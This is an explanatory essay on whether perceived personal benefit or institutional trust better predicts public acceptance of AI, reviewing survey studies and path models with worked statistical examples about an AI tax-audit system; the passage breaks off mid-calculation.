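# Personal Benefit or Institutional Trust: What Better Predicts Public Acceptance of AI

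## What acceptance, personal benefit and institutional trust mean, and how surveys compare them

Public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's approval of particular uses of the technology, or at least their willingness to tolerate them. AI here means computer systems that produce predictions, recommendations, text or decisions from the data they receive. People differ greatly in how much AI they accept at work, in public services and in their own lives. Two competing explanations are that people accept AI they expect to benefit from, and that they accept AI run and overseen by institutions they trust. A third view is that these causes are not separate, since trusting an institution may lead someone to expect more benefit from what it does.

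In 2023, over 90% of the roughly 50 tax administrations in a forum of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had introduced AI or were introducing it, up from over 40% five years earlier (OECD, *From mechanics to machine learning*, 2026). They most commonly use it to detect fraud and evasion. *Survey experiment* (Decuypere and Van de Vijver, 2023) described to Belgian respondents a fraud-detection system in which tax auditors choose some returns to check based on experience, and AI chooses others using information about past fraudsters.

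Suppose Lotte reads this description and approves of the plan. She may approve because she fills in her tax return honestly and expects a system that finds real cheats to leave her alone. Or she may have no idea what the system will do for her, and approve because she thinks the tax office is competent and fair. She would tick the same box on a questionnaire either way. But she would lose the first reason if audits of honest people went on as before, and the second if the office turned out to have hidden its errors.

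### Acceptance, use, trust in systems and support for regulation

Lotte accepts the system but cannot use it herself; the tax office uses it on her. Many researchers nevertheless define acceptance by use. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025, defines it as a behavioural willingness to use AI. That definition suits a chatbot, which people can choose not to use, but not an audit system or a police camera, whose subjects cannot opt out.

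Acceptance and use also differ in the data. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, measured them separately. It measured acceptance with the question "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI", either in general or in a named application such as healthcare or hiring, with answers from "not at all" to "completely". It measured use by how often people intentionally use AI tools. In Australia and New Zealand, half of adults used such tools at least every few months, yet only 15 to 17% accepted AI highly or completely, the lowest shares in the survey. The interviews date from the end of 2024, so the levels will have changed since, but the gap between use and acceptance is unlikely to have closed.

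Trust in AI systems means willingness to rely on the systems themselves, for instance by acting on their output or giving them personal data. In the same survey, 46% were willing to trust AI and 72% accepted it at least moderately, so at least a quarter of respondents accepted AI without being willing to trust it. Trust and acceptance were still closely related, with a correlation of .70, compared with .48 between trust and use. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step.

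Support for regulating AI is easy to mistake for rejection of it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70% of people think AI needs regulation and 72% accept it at least moderately, so at least four in ten must hold both views. People may want regulation because they would like to be rid of AI, or because they are content to have it but want limits on it.

Acceptance also differs from perceived legitimacy, which is the belief that a body has the right to decide and that others should respect its decisions. Lotte's neighbour may dislike the audit system and still think the tax office was entitled to adopt it.

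### Benefit to whom, and trust in whom

Perceived personal benefit is a person's belief that AI is or will be good for them. Perceived societal benefit is the belief that AI is or will be good for society, or for people in general. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people whether they think AI will benefit them, while other surveys ask whether AI is good or bad for society. Both examples come from *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview of opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

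People's answers about society and about themselves can differ sharply. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British poll of May 2023 in which 64% expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 14% were fairly or very worried about its effect on their own current job. The poll concerns harm, but answers about benefit can differ in the same way. Lotte might expect no personal benefit from better audits and still be glad that cheats pay what they owe. Several surveys measure only whether people think the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, without specifying for whom, so they are of little use for comparing personal benefit with trust.

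General institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, courts, companies or science, measured by questions that do not mention AI, such as how much a person trusts the national government. AI-specific institutional trust is confidence that such bodies will develop, use or regulate AI in the public interest. The OECD added a question about this to its 2025 survey on trust in public institutions and reported the results in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The question asks how confident people are, on a scale from 0 to 10, that government agencies will achieve six outcomes when they use AI. On average across member countries, 43% were confident that AI would bring services better suited to individual needs, 42% that it would cut costs, and 37% that humans would oversee critical decisions. Fewer were confident that agencies would treat people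 fairly (35%), be open about where they use AI (34%) or protect personal information (32%).

Two of those six outcomes are benefits, so adding the answers into a single score of trust in government's use of AI mixes some expected benefit into the trust measure.

General and AI-specific trust are related, but the relation differs between individuals and countries. The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but high-trust countries are not reliably more optimistic than low-trust ones. Correlations between national averages therefore cannot show how trust and optimism are related among individuals. Answers also depend on which institution the question names. Respondents in the 47-country survey had high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, and generally less in government.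 For Lotte, the relevant institution is the tax office, so a question about technology companies would not measure trust in that office.

### What "predicts better" can mean

Suppose that a survey has measured acceptance, personal benefit and trust in the tax office in a thousand people like Lotte. A correlation with acceptance is the simplest measure of prediction, but people who expect benefit will often be the same people who trust the office, so each correlation picks up some of the other factor. Regression is the usual way to pull them apart. It looks for the weights on benefit and trust that bring the following sum as close as possible to the answers people gave:

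acceptance = constant + *b*₁ × benefit + *b*₂ × trust + error

The weight on trust shows how acceptance differs between people who expect the same benefit but differ in trust. Because questionnaires use different scales, researchers often express every answer in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The weight is then called a standardised coefficient. It is the change in acceptance, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in one predictor while the others stay fixed.

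An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice of measure. Let benefit correlate .50 with acceptance, trust .45 with acceptance, and benefit and trust .60 with each other. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of benefit is

(.50 − .45 × .60) / (1 − .60²) = .36

and the same calculation for trust gives .23. On this measure benefit wins clearly.

Explained variance is the share of the differences in acceptance that a predictor accounts for. For a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation. The correlation of .70 between trust in AI systems and acceptance in the 47-country survey means that either one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. In the invented example, benefit and trust together explain 29% of the variance in acceptance. Only benefit can account for 8 of these percentage points, and only trust for another 4. Either could account for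 the remaining 17 because benefit and trust overlap, and a regression cannot determine how to divide those points between them.

A path model assumes a causal order among the variables, drawn as arrows, and estimates a regression for each step. If trust leads people to expect benefit, and expected benefit leads them to accept AI, then benefit is a mediator, a variable through which one factor affects another. Trust then has a direct effect on acceptance of .23 and an indirect effect through benefit of .22, the product of the two steps (.60 × .36). Its total effect is .45, larger than benefit's effect of .36, which is entirely direct. If the model instead assumes that benefit builds trust, benefit has the larger total effect, .50 compared with .23 for trust.

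| Measure in the invented example | Personal benefit | Institutional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with acceptance | .50 | .45 |
| Standardised coefficient | .36 | .23 |
| Variance that only this factor explains | 8% | 4% |
| Total effect if trust shapes benefit | .36 | .45 |
| Total effect if benefit shapes trust | .50 | .23 |

All five rows describe the same thousand people. The data fit both sets of arrows equally well, so researchers have to choose between them on other grounds. For the same reason, the choice of other predictors in a regression matters. If trust in the tax office affects acceptance by making people trust the audit system, and researchers add trust in the system as a predictor, the coefficient of trust in the office will shrink, although its total effect has not changed.

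None of this shows how acceptance would shift if someone changed one of the factors. A government deciding whether to make AI more useful or its oversight more credible needs to know how much acceptance shifts when benefit or trust changes, and how hard each is to change. The University of Melbourne and KPMG state that their correlations and models show associations and do not establish causes. The same limit applies to their path model, in which institutional factors are the strongest driver of trust in AI.

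Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, because they randomly assign what each person sees. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, such as two audit systems that differ in accuracy and in who supervises them. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them. A publicised failure, meaning a harmful or unjust outcome of an AI system or algorithm that becomes widely known, can also shift trust, but people aren't randomly assigned to hear about it.

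In the second and larger part of the Belgian tax study, Decuypere and Van de Vijver told 2,366 respondents that, of 100 people due for a check, the AI system would pick 20, 50 or 80. As its share rose from 20 to 80, ratings of how well the procedure keeps out bias rose from 4.42 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. Ratings of general fairness did not shift significantly. The rise was smaller among people who trusted the tax administration more, which makes trust a moderator, a factor that alters the strength of another factor's effect. Perhaps people who distrust the auditors are most pleased to see a machine take over some of the auditors' choices. The researchers assigned the share of AI at random, so they can attribute the overall rise to it. But they only measured trust, so something else that goes with trust could explain the difference. They also asked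 about fairness rather than acceptance, and the two are at best related.

### How unevenly researchers measure these things

Many of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed use "trust", "acceptability" and "attitude" without clear definitions and with overlapping meanings, and few separate what people feel about AI from what they think of it or intend to do. The word "trust" appears more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on trust specifically. It may refer to trust in a machine's reliability, a developer's honesty or a whole healthcare system. Nearly 60% of the studies are surveys and about 12% are survey experiments, so most of the evidence is correlational. The United States is the subject of 28% of the studies, and few cover South America or Africa. Because the studies vary so much, the reviewers described recurring patterns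 and did not calculate an average effect, so their review cannot show whether benefit or trust better predicts acceptance.

Dreksler and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no settled theories and no established way to measure the same concept across studies. They list eight kinds of question that surveys use to measure people's general stance on AI, including approval, excitement, and the balance of benefits and risks, and know of no study that systematically compares the answers. Two British surveys from May 2023 show how the form of the question can affect whether the public appears optimistic or pessimistic. In one, 19% were optimistic about the overall impact of AI and 35% were pessimistic. In the other, where people rated AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, 41% gave a positive score and 27% a negative one.

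Surveys also differ in how they choose respondents. In a database of survey questions that the GovAI overview draws on, 43% of the studies with information on sampling recruited people online with no attempt to match the population, and only 18% used a probability sample, in which everybody has a known chance of selection. Many respondents also have no firm view. On the OECD's question about AI in government, 25% of answers were neutral or "do not know". Unlike survey respondents, who give the answer that comes to mind, members of a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population, have time to study an issue and deliberate before they make recommendations.

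Measuring benefit more reliably than trust, or trust more reliably than benefit, can be enough to change which one looks like the better predictor. Many surveys measure a general attitude with a single question, and nobody has systematically checked how reliable those questions are. If the survey in the invented example measured benefit well, with several questions, but trust with one question so poor that half of the variation in the answers was noise, the standardised coefficient of benefit would rise from .36 to .45 and that of trust would fall from .23 to .13, even though people's attitudes were the same. When a study finds benefit far ahead of trust, the gap may be real or may only reflect more careful measurement of benefit. The comparisons that deserve most weight measure both factors in the same people with similar care, and keep both clearly separate from the approval they are supposed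 to predict.

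## The case for perceived benefit as the stronger predictor

The benefit view holds that people accept a new technology when they expect its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. Trust in whoever runs it matters less, and mostly to people who can't judge the benefits for themselves. On this view, Lotte approves of the audit system because she expects it to work, and her confidence in the tax office adds little. Philipp Brauner, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, said in an interview with Dolan (2025) in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that pointing to tangible benefits may raise acceptance of AI more than reducing its risks would. He called this controversial, given the real dangers of data breaches and misinformation.

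### How a model of office software became a model of AI acceptance

The view began with a business problem in the 1980s. American firms were spending billions of dollars a year on office computers, and the money was wasted if employees didn't use the new programs. Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, proposed a way to predict whether they would. In his model, a program's features affect how motivated people are to use it, and their motivation determines whether they do. A firm could therefore show employees a prototype, perhaps only on videotape, and measure their motivation to predict whether they would use the program. Davis tested the model on 100 people who used computers at work and on 40 business students who tried two graphics programs.

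In the technology acceptance model, people's motivation to use a program depends on whether they believe it would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and whether they believe using it would take little effort (perceived ease of use). Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, wrote six questions to measure each belief and tested them on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness correlated .63 with how much people in one group said they used a program, and .85 with how much people in a second group expected to use one. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at .45 and .59, and Davis's regressions suggested that ease of use matters largely because it makes a program seem more useful.

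*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) followed up with people after 14 weeks and found that perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in their intentions to use the technology. Those intentions correlated .63 with actual use. What people thought others wanted them to do had no effect on their intentions.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to AI, often under the newer name "performance expectancy". TheoryHub, an online catalogue of academic theories, still defines *performance expectancy* in terms of gains in job performance. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) pooled 40 studies of AI and found that usefulness and performance expectancy affect people's intention to use it indirectly, through trust and attitudes. So usefulness may need trust to have its effect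 even on a person's own use of a technology, which Davis built the model to explain.

AI also does not fully fit the idea of a tool that someone chooses to use. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a synthesis of 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people, treats AI both as a tool and as an agent that makes decisions partly on its own. It finds that acceptance depends on AI's role as well as its capability.

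The larger change came when researchers applied the model to approval instead of use. Davis limited it to systems that people choose to use for their work. To apply it to Lotte, who cannot opt out of an audit, researchers have to replace "this program would help me do my job" with something like "AI does good", and "I will use it" with "I approve of the tax office using it". The high correlations from 1989 make it plausible that expected benefit also drives approval, but they are not evidence that it does. The 1989 research also did not test expected benefit against institutional trust. An office worker choosing a graphics program had little reason to think about who oversaw it.

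### Benefit and approval in the United States and Germany

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. It also surveyed 425 students who were finishing a graduate course on AI. Unlike many later surveys, it asked separately whether AI would benefit the respondent and whether it would benefit society. It then asked whether AI should be used, whether somebody should manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it. Respondents answered first about AI in general and then about particular applications. Before answering about each application, they read two sentences that gave an argument for it and an argument against it. For predictive policing, they read that AI helps the police decide where to send officers,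 and that critics think it only increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that about 45% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally, and about 45% expected it to benefit society. Both beliefs predicted much greater support for using AI. They were far less useful for predicting whether a person wanted careful management or government regulation. Those preferences depended more on political orientation and on individualism, the preference for a small role for government.

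These results come from a path model in which benefit leads to support. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that models with different paths could fit the same data equally well, and they found only mild evidence for the paths from benefit to support. The full model explained 47% of the variance in support for use, but that figure is shaky because the model reproduced the spread of those answers poorly, and the misfit disappeared when they removed the paths from benefit.

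The model also lacks a measure of institutional trust. Its closest measure is a techno-scepticism scale, which includes the statement that new technologies are more about profits than about making people's lives better. Agreeing with that statement comes close to distrusting the companies involved. Techno-scepticism was one of four cultural values in the model, along with individualism, egalitarianism and general risk aversion. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the paths from these values, the variance that the model explained in perceived personal benefit fell from 27% to 13%. The benefit people expect from AI therefore depends partly on their outlook on society and technology, and may depend partly on whom they distrust.

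Supporters of the benefit view can point to a strong association in a German survey. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people to each rate a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years, such as "AI improves our health" or "AI decides about our death". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variance in the overall ratings, with standardised coefficients of .67 for benefit and −.49 for risk.

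That figure describes differences between statements, not between people, where a figure so high would be astonishing. Brauner and colleagues averaged each statement's ratings, from roughly 230 people, and then ran the regression on the 71 averages. The test's degrees of freedom, 3 and 67, confirm this, since three predictors, a constant and 67 residual degrees of freedom add up to 71 cases. Averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to individuals, so the regression explains why Germans as a group prefer AI that improves health to AI that decides about death, but not why one German accepts an application that her neighbour rejects.

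Brauner and colleagues also averaged each person's ratings over the 15 statements, which makes it possible to compare people. Perceived benefit correlated .87 with overall evaluation. The paper reports two slightly different correlations for perceived risk, −.71 and −.75. With either value, the published correlations imply that benefit and risk together explain about 80% of the variance between people, with a standardised coefficient of roughly .7 for benefit and −.3 for risk. Benefit is therefore the stronger predictor by a wider margin across people than across statements.

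Brauner and colleagues compared perceived benefit with perceived risk, though, not institutional trust. They used three questions to measure trust in other people, and dropped it from their regressions because it was not a significant predictor. They did not ask about trust in a ministry or a technology company, and trust in other people is a poor stand-in for either. They did ask what the main focus of AI governance should be, and 45% chose human control and supervision, more than three times as many as chose any other answer. Respondents therefore cared about oversight when asked about it, even though their ratings closely followed usefulness.

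### Benefit against trust in government in the United Kingdom and Japan

Comparing perceived benefit and institutional trust directly requires an equation that includes both. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) provides such an equation for government use of AI. The data come from a November 2024 survey of online panel members, limited to the 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan who answered every question needed for the analysis. Respondents rated their support for using AI to perform simple routine tasks and complex tasks in public administration, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). Average support for simple tasks was 2.72 in the United Kingdom and 3.08 in Japan, compared with 2.23 and 2.75 for complex tasks.

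Respondents rated their trust in government on a scale from 1 to 7. They used the same scale to respond to three statements about AI: that it has many beneficial applications, that "AI scares me", and that "I know how AI technology can help me". Pickering and colleagues label the last one self-efficacy, meaning confidence in one's own ability to deal with AI. The study measured benefit and trust with one question each, so neither has the advantage of a longer, more reliable scale.

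For each country and type of task, the researchers ran one regression without the three AI attitudes and one with them. Both included age, sex, education, political position, willingness to take risks, trust in government and trust in other people. For simple tasks in the United Kingdom, a one-point rise in trust in government was associated with a 0.134-point rise in support in the first regression. Adding the three attitudes reduced that coefficient to 0.063 and raised the explained variance from 12% to 39%. The coefficient for beneficial applications was 0.355.

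To compare the coefficients in standard deviations, multiply each by the standard deviation of its predictor and divide by that of the outcome. Support for simple tasks in the United Kingdom has a standard deviation of 1.37, the question about beneficial applications 1.62, and trust in government 1.57. This gives

benefit: 0.355 × 1.62 / 1.37 = .42

trust in government: 0.063 × 1.57 / 1.37 = .07

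so benefit's coefficient is almost six times as large as trust's. The table applies the same conversion to the other outcomes.

| Standardised coefficient | UK, simple tasks | UK, complex tasks | Japan, simple tasks | Japan, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | .42 | .29 | .34 | .24 |
| "I know how AI technology can help me" | .07 | .09 | .12 | .18 |
| "AI scares me" | −.19 | −.20 | −.05 | −.09 |
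| Trust in government | .07 | .05 | .06 | .08 |
| Trust in government, without the AI attitudes | .15 | .12 | .09 | .11 |
| Explained variance without and with the AI attitudes | 12%, 39% | 9%, 27% | 8%, 23% | 7%, 19% |

Perceived benefit has a much larger coefficient than trust in government in every column. This would be true even if trust in government led people to think well of AI. The total effect of trust, which is its coefficient when the AI attitudes are left out, would still be at most .15, less than half of benefit's coefficient in the same column.

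The jump from 12% to 39% overstates the case for benefit, because three attitudes entered the equation together and fear of AI is one of them. The share that benefit alone explains can be estimated from its coefficient and standard error. Dividing 0.355 by its standard error of 0.025 gives a *t* value of 14.2. The variance that only this predictor explains is then

*t*² × (1 − explained variance) / residual degrees of freedom = 14.2² × .612 / 976 = .13

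or about 13 percentage points. The same calculation for trust in government gives 0.4. The other points of the rise belong to fear, to self-efficacy, or to what the predictors share.

Pickering and colleagues checked these results with a cruder measure, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as support. They used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict who supports AI in at least one type of task and who supports it in both. When the models include the AI attitudes, the coefficient of benefit is large and highly significant in all four, while the coefficient of trust in government is not statistically significant in any. In the United Kingdom, each extra point on the benefit scale roughly doubles the odds that a person supports AI in at least one type of task. An extra point of trust raises those odds by about 7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

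Pickering and colleagues nevertheless describe trust in government as a "robust and consistent predictor". This description fits the regressions on the five-point ratings that leave out AI attitudes, since trust is significant in all of them. When the attitudes are included, trust is significant in three of the four regressions on ratings and in none of the logistic models. Pickering and colleagues also judge the effects of the AI attitudes to be comparable in strength to that of institutional trust, but their own coefficients for benefit contradict this. Still, a nonsignificant result does not prove that trust has no effect. The logistic models reduce the five-point rating to yes or no, which discards information and makes weak associations harder to detect, and trust's coefficient is positive in every model. The results would fit a small association between trust and support, perhaps half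 of which disappears once the models include people's views of AI.

Both samples came from online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other people, and the Japanese sample included few very old people. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a complex task. None of these limitations obviously favours benefit over trust, but the wording of the benefit question is a more serious concern.

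### Whether benefit questions restate the approval they predict

Suppose a survey asks whether AI has many beneficial applications, and then whether AI should perform routine tasks in government. People who simply like AI will tend to say yes to both, so the first answer will predict the second without being a reason for it. Liking AI does not strengthen the link between trust in government and acceptance in the same way, because the question about trust does not mention AI.

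The same complaint applies to the German ratings. Respondents rated benefit from useless to useful and gave their overall evaluation from negative to positive within seconds of each other. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that support for AI use was "strikingly similar" to perceived benefit.

Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, reconstructed much of the technology acceptance model from newspaper articles that had nothing to do with technology acceptance. They used a program that infers how close words are in meaning from how often they occur together, and they didn't ask anyone whether a piece of software was useful. Some of the correlation between "useful" and "I intend to use it" may therefore reflect how these words are used in English rather than the psychology of users.

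The best reply begins with the fact that people answer the questions differently. In the United Kingdom, the average answer on beneficial applications was 4.29, slightly above the middle of its scale, while support for both types of task was below the middle of its own. Many respondents must think that AI has its uses and still not want it in public administration. German respondents also separated usefulness from overall evaluation. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated AI that supervises behaviour in public at +4 for usefulness but −22 overall. They rated AI art that sells for money at −38 for usefulness but −16 overall.

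This shows that the questions differ in meaning, but a general liking for AI could still raise the answers to both. If the benefit question for simple tasks in the United Kingdom measured only reasons for approval, and not approval itself, benefit's coefficient would be lower than .42. Trust's would rise, though probably not above .15, its value when the equation includes no AI attitudes. For the two to be equal, nearly two-thirds of benefit's coefficient would have to come from the question's overlap with approval. For the other three outcomes in the table, the required share ranges from 56% to 73%.

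Judging from the surveys alone, overlap probably explains some of benefit's lead over general trust in government, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Gefen and Larsen found that answers from real people fit the technology acceptance model significantly better than word patterns do, so the model captures more than patterns in wording. The American surveys are evidence against another form of overlap, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. That habit would have linked perceived benefit to support for regulation as well as to support for use, but the link to regulation was weak. Neither finding measures the overlap in the British and Japanese data. Experiments that vary how well a system works can avoid the problem because they do not have to ask people whether they see a benefit.

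The comparison is also uneven because it compares a belief about AI with general trust in the government. A question about trust in the government's use of AI would probably predict support better. But it would be open to the same complaint of overlap, since people who dislike AI in government are unlikely to say that the government will use it well.

The evidence is much weaker for personal benefit. A respondent reading "There are many beneficial applications of AI" could be thinking of cancer patients or of companies, because the statement doesn't specify who benefits. The only statement in the British and Japanese survey that mentions help for the respondent is "I know how AI technology can help me". Its standardised coefficient for simple tasks in the United Kingdom is .07, the same as for trust in government. The coefficient is higher in Japan, reaching .18 for complex tasks, more than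 twice the figure for trust.

A defender of the benefit view can answer that the statement measures personal benefit poorly, because it mixes knowing about AI with gaining from it. Someone who knows how AI could help her is also likely to agree that it has beneficial applications, so her answer to the broader question may partly reflect personal benefit. That is fair, but the large coefficients in Pickering and colleagues' study are still for the belief that AI benefits somebody. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did ask people directly whether AI would benefit them personally, but did not measure institutional trust for comparison. For someone like Lotte, who may expect nothing for herself from better audits, the difference between believing that AI benefits somebody and believing that it benefits her could determine whether benefit or trust better predicts what she accepts.

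## The case for institutional trust as the stronger predictor

On the institutional trust view, people accept AI when they trust the bodies that build, run and regulate it. A taxpayer cannot inspect the program that picks tax returns for audit, and she would learn little if she could. But after years of dealing with the tax office, she has some idea of how it treats people and whether it corrects its mistakes. Supporters of this view think she judges the program more by that experience than by what she expects to gain from it, because she has no good way to estimate the gain.

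### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Most people cannot judge how an AI system works or how often it goes wrong, but they form an opinion of it anyway because it affects them. An organisation is easier to judge because it has a reputation and a history of dealing with people. The argument is that people therefore judge the organisation and apply that judgement to its AI. If this is right, trust should predict acceptance well, and best among people who know least about the technology.

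*Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000) tested whether trust matters more when people know less about a hazard. It asked 91 people how risky and beneficial they considered 25 hazardous technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities managing it. For hazards that people knew little about, those who trusted the authorities saw much less risk and more benefit. For hazards that people knew well, trust had no significant correlation with either. Hazards that seemed risky also tended to seem less beneficial, but this link weakened after controlling for trust. Some of what looks like people weighing risks against benefits may therefore be trust affecting their view of both.

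A much larger replication supports only part of this. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to 1,070 German and Dutch students and American online participants. They added eight hazards to the original 25 and registered their main analysis in advance. People who trusted the authorities again saw less risk (a standardised coefficient of −.16) and more benefit (.16). But trust did not matter more to people who felt they knew little. Its link with perceived risk was slightly weaker for them (−.15) than for people who felt they knew a lot (−.18), and its link with perceived benefit did not differ significantly with knowledge.

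Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that people have changed since 2000 because they can now look things up online. Both studies measured how much people *feel* they know. Someone who feels well informed about AI may be no better at checking an audit program than someone who doesn't, so the replication doesn't show whether real experts rely less on trust.

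The replication also suggests a different reason why trust might matter. In exploratory analyses by Pauer and colleagues, trust was more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt they had too little personal control over a hazard (−.13, compared with −.10 among people who felt they had more), mainly for hazards that people often encounter. Perhaps trust matters because people depend on authorities, however much they know. Lotte could study machine learning for a year and still need the tax office to correct its mistakes.

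This version suits AI in public services better than the original, because people usually can't opt out of them. But the difference between −.13 and −.10 is small, and AI was not among the 33 hazards. The replication therefore supports a link between trust in authorities and how people see a technology, but it gives no reason to think the link is stronger than the one between expected benefit and acceptance.

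### The path model from 47 countries

For AI itself, the main evidence comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) used a path model to compare four groups of possible influences, or "drivers", on trust in AI systems and on acceptance. The model combines the answers of 46,524 people, who were each asked about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. Most respondents fit the trust view's starting assumption, since 61% had no training in AI and half reported limited knowledge of it.

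The knowledge driver covers training in AI, how well people think they understand and can use it, and whether they know which common technologies contain it. The motivational driver is how much people expect a range of benefits from AI, and the uncertainty driver is how concerned they are about a range of risks. The institutional driver combines the belief that current laws, rules and governance are enough to make AI use safe with confidence in institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". These institutions are governments, technology companies, other commercial organisations, universities and research institutions, and healthcare institutions.

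In the model, each driver affects acceptance directly and also through trust in AI systems, which here covers both willingness to rely on them and the belief that they are trustworthy. Expected benefits have the larger direct effect on acceptance, .22 compared with .17 for institutions. But institutions have a far larger effect on trust in AI systems, .62 compared with .23, and trust in AI systems has an effect of .43 on acceptance. Multiplying the two steps of the indirect route and adding the direct effect gives

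institutions: .17 + .62 × .43 = .44

benefits: .22 + .23 × .43 = .32

so institutions have the larger total effect. The table gives the same calculation for all four drivers.

| Driver | Direct effect on acceptance | Effect on trust in AI systems | Indirect effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions (safeguards and confidence) | .17 | .62 | .27 | .44 |
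| Expected benefits | .22 | .23 | .10 | .32 |
| AI literacy | .12 | .11 | .05 | .17 |
| Perceived risks | −.05 | −.08 | −.03 | −.08 |

About 60% of the effect of institutional trust runs through trust in AI systems, compared with about 30% of the effect of benefits. The ranking therefore depends on whether a regression includes trust in AI systems. Leaving it out would give coefficients close to the total effects and put institutional trust first, while including it as another predictor would give the direct effects and put benefits first. For Lotte, the total effects make more sense if she trusts the program *because* she trusts the tax office.

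The model explains 79% of the variance in trust in AI systems and 72% of the variance in acceptance. These figures are not comparable with those from the British and Japanese regressions, because Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates the attitude behind a set of answers and removes much of the noise in them. Their percentages refer to these estimated attitudes. The 72% also includes the contribution of trust in AI systems, which is closely related to acceptance, so it does not measure how much institutions explain.

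The model also pools people from different countries. On average, Nigerian respondents gave much higher ratings than Finns for trust in AI, acceptance, expected benefits and the adequacy of current laws. Part of each association in the model may therefore come from differences between countries, including how readily people choose high numbers on a scale. It is unclear whether this favours institutions or benefits as the stronger predictor.

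A similar model fitted the group's earlier data from 17 countries, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. KPMG, a firm that advises clients on AI, helped fund the survey, though the university's researchers conducted it independently. The funding is a less serious concern than what the institutional questions measure, because a problem with the questions would recur in every survey that used them.

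### Whether the institutional questions restate acceptance

The model uses people's belief that current laws make the use of AI safe to predict their trust in AI systems, which is measured partly by whether they think the systems are safe and secure. Anyone who believes that the laws make the use of AI safe must also believe that it is safe. The model's largest coefficient, .62, therefore connects two sets of questions that partly overlap.

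Confidence that institutions will use AI in the public interest raises a similar problem. It is hard to believe that a hospital will use AI in the public interest without also believing that its AI will do some good, so the institutional driver probably includes some expected benefit, as the OECD's questions about government use of AI do. It may also include a general liking for AI, since a person who dislikes the technology may report low confidence even in a hospital she thinks highly of.

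Benefit questions have the same weakness, so what matters is how much *more* the institutional questions overlap with acceptance. Suppose that the total effect of benefits is right and that some share of the institutional effect is only overlap. The two would be equal if

.44 × (1 − share) = .32

which gives a share of 27%. The corresponding share for benefit's lead in the British and Japanese data was at least 56%. The lead of institutions in the 47-country model is therefore much easier to explain away.

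Defenders of the model can point out that respondents clearly distinguish between institutions. In advanced economies, 50% had high confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest, but only 26% had high confidence in their government, and 42% had low confidence in it. If respondents were only reporting how much they liked AI, they would have given every institution the same score. They also judge the laws separately from whether they accept AI. Since 72% accept AI at least moderately and only 43% consider current laws adequate, at least 29% accept it without considering the laws adequate.

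These figures show that people understand the questions as different. We learn less from them about the model, which estimates the institutional driver from what the answers have in common. If Lotte trusts universities with AI and her neighbour trusts the government with it, that difference has little effect on the estimate. The estimate mainly reflects people's tendency to give high or low answers throughout, which could come from a general trust in institutions or a general liking for AI, and the model cannot separate the two.

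### Why general and AI-specific trust give opposite rankings

Perceived benefit predicted acceptance far better than general trust in government did in the British and Japanese regressions, but less well than institutional trust did in the 47-country model. The countries and statistical methods differ, but differences in the wording of the trust questions alone could explain the reversal.

Imagine a survey in which trust in the tax office correlates .15 with acceptance of AI audits, and liking for AI correlates .60 with it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let trust and liking be unrelated. The survey also asks whether the tax office will use AI in the public interest, and people's answers depend in equal parts on their trust in the office and their liking for AI. The answers then correlate with acceptance at

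(.15 + .60) / √2 = .53

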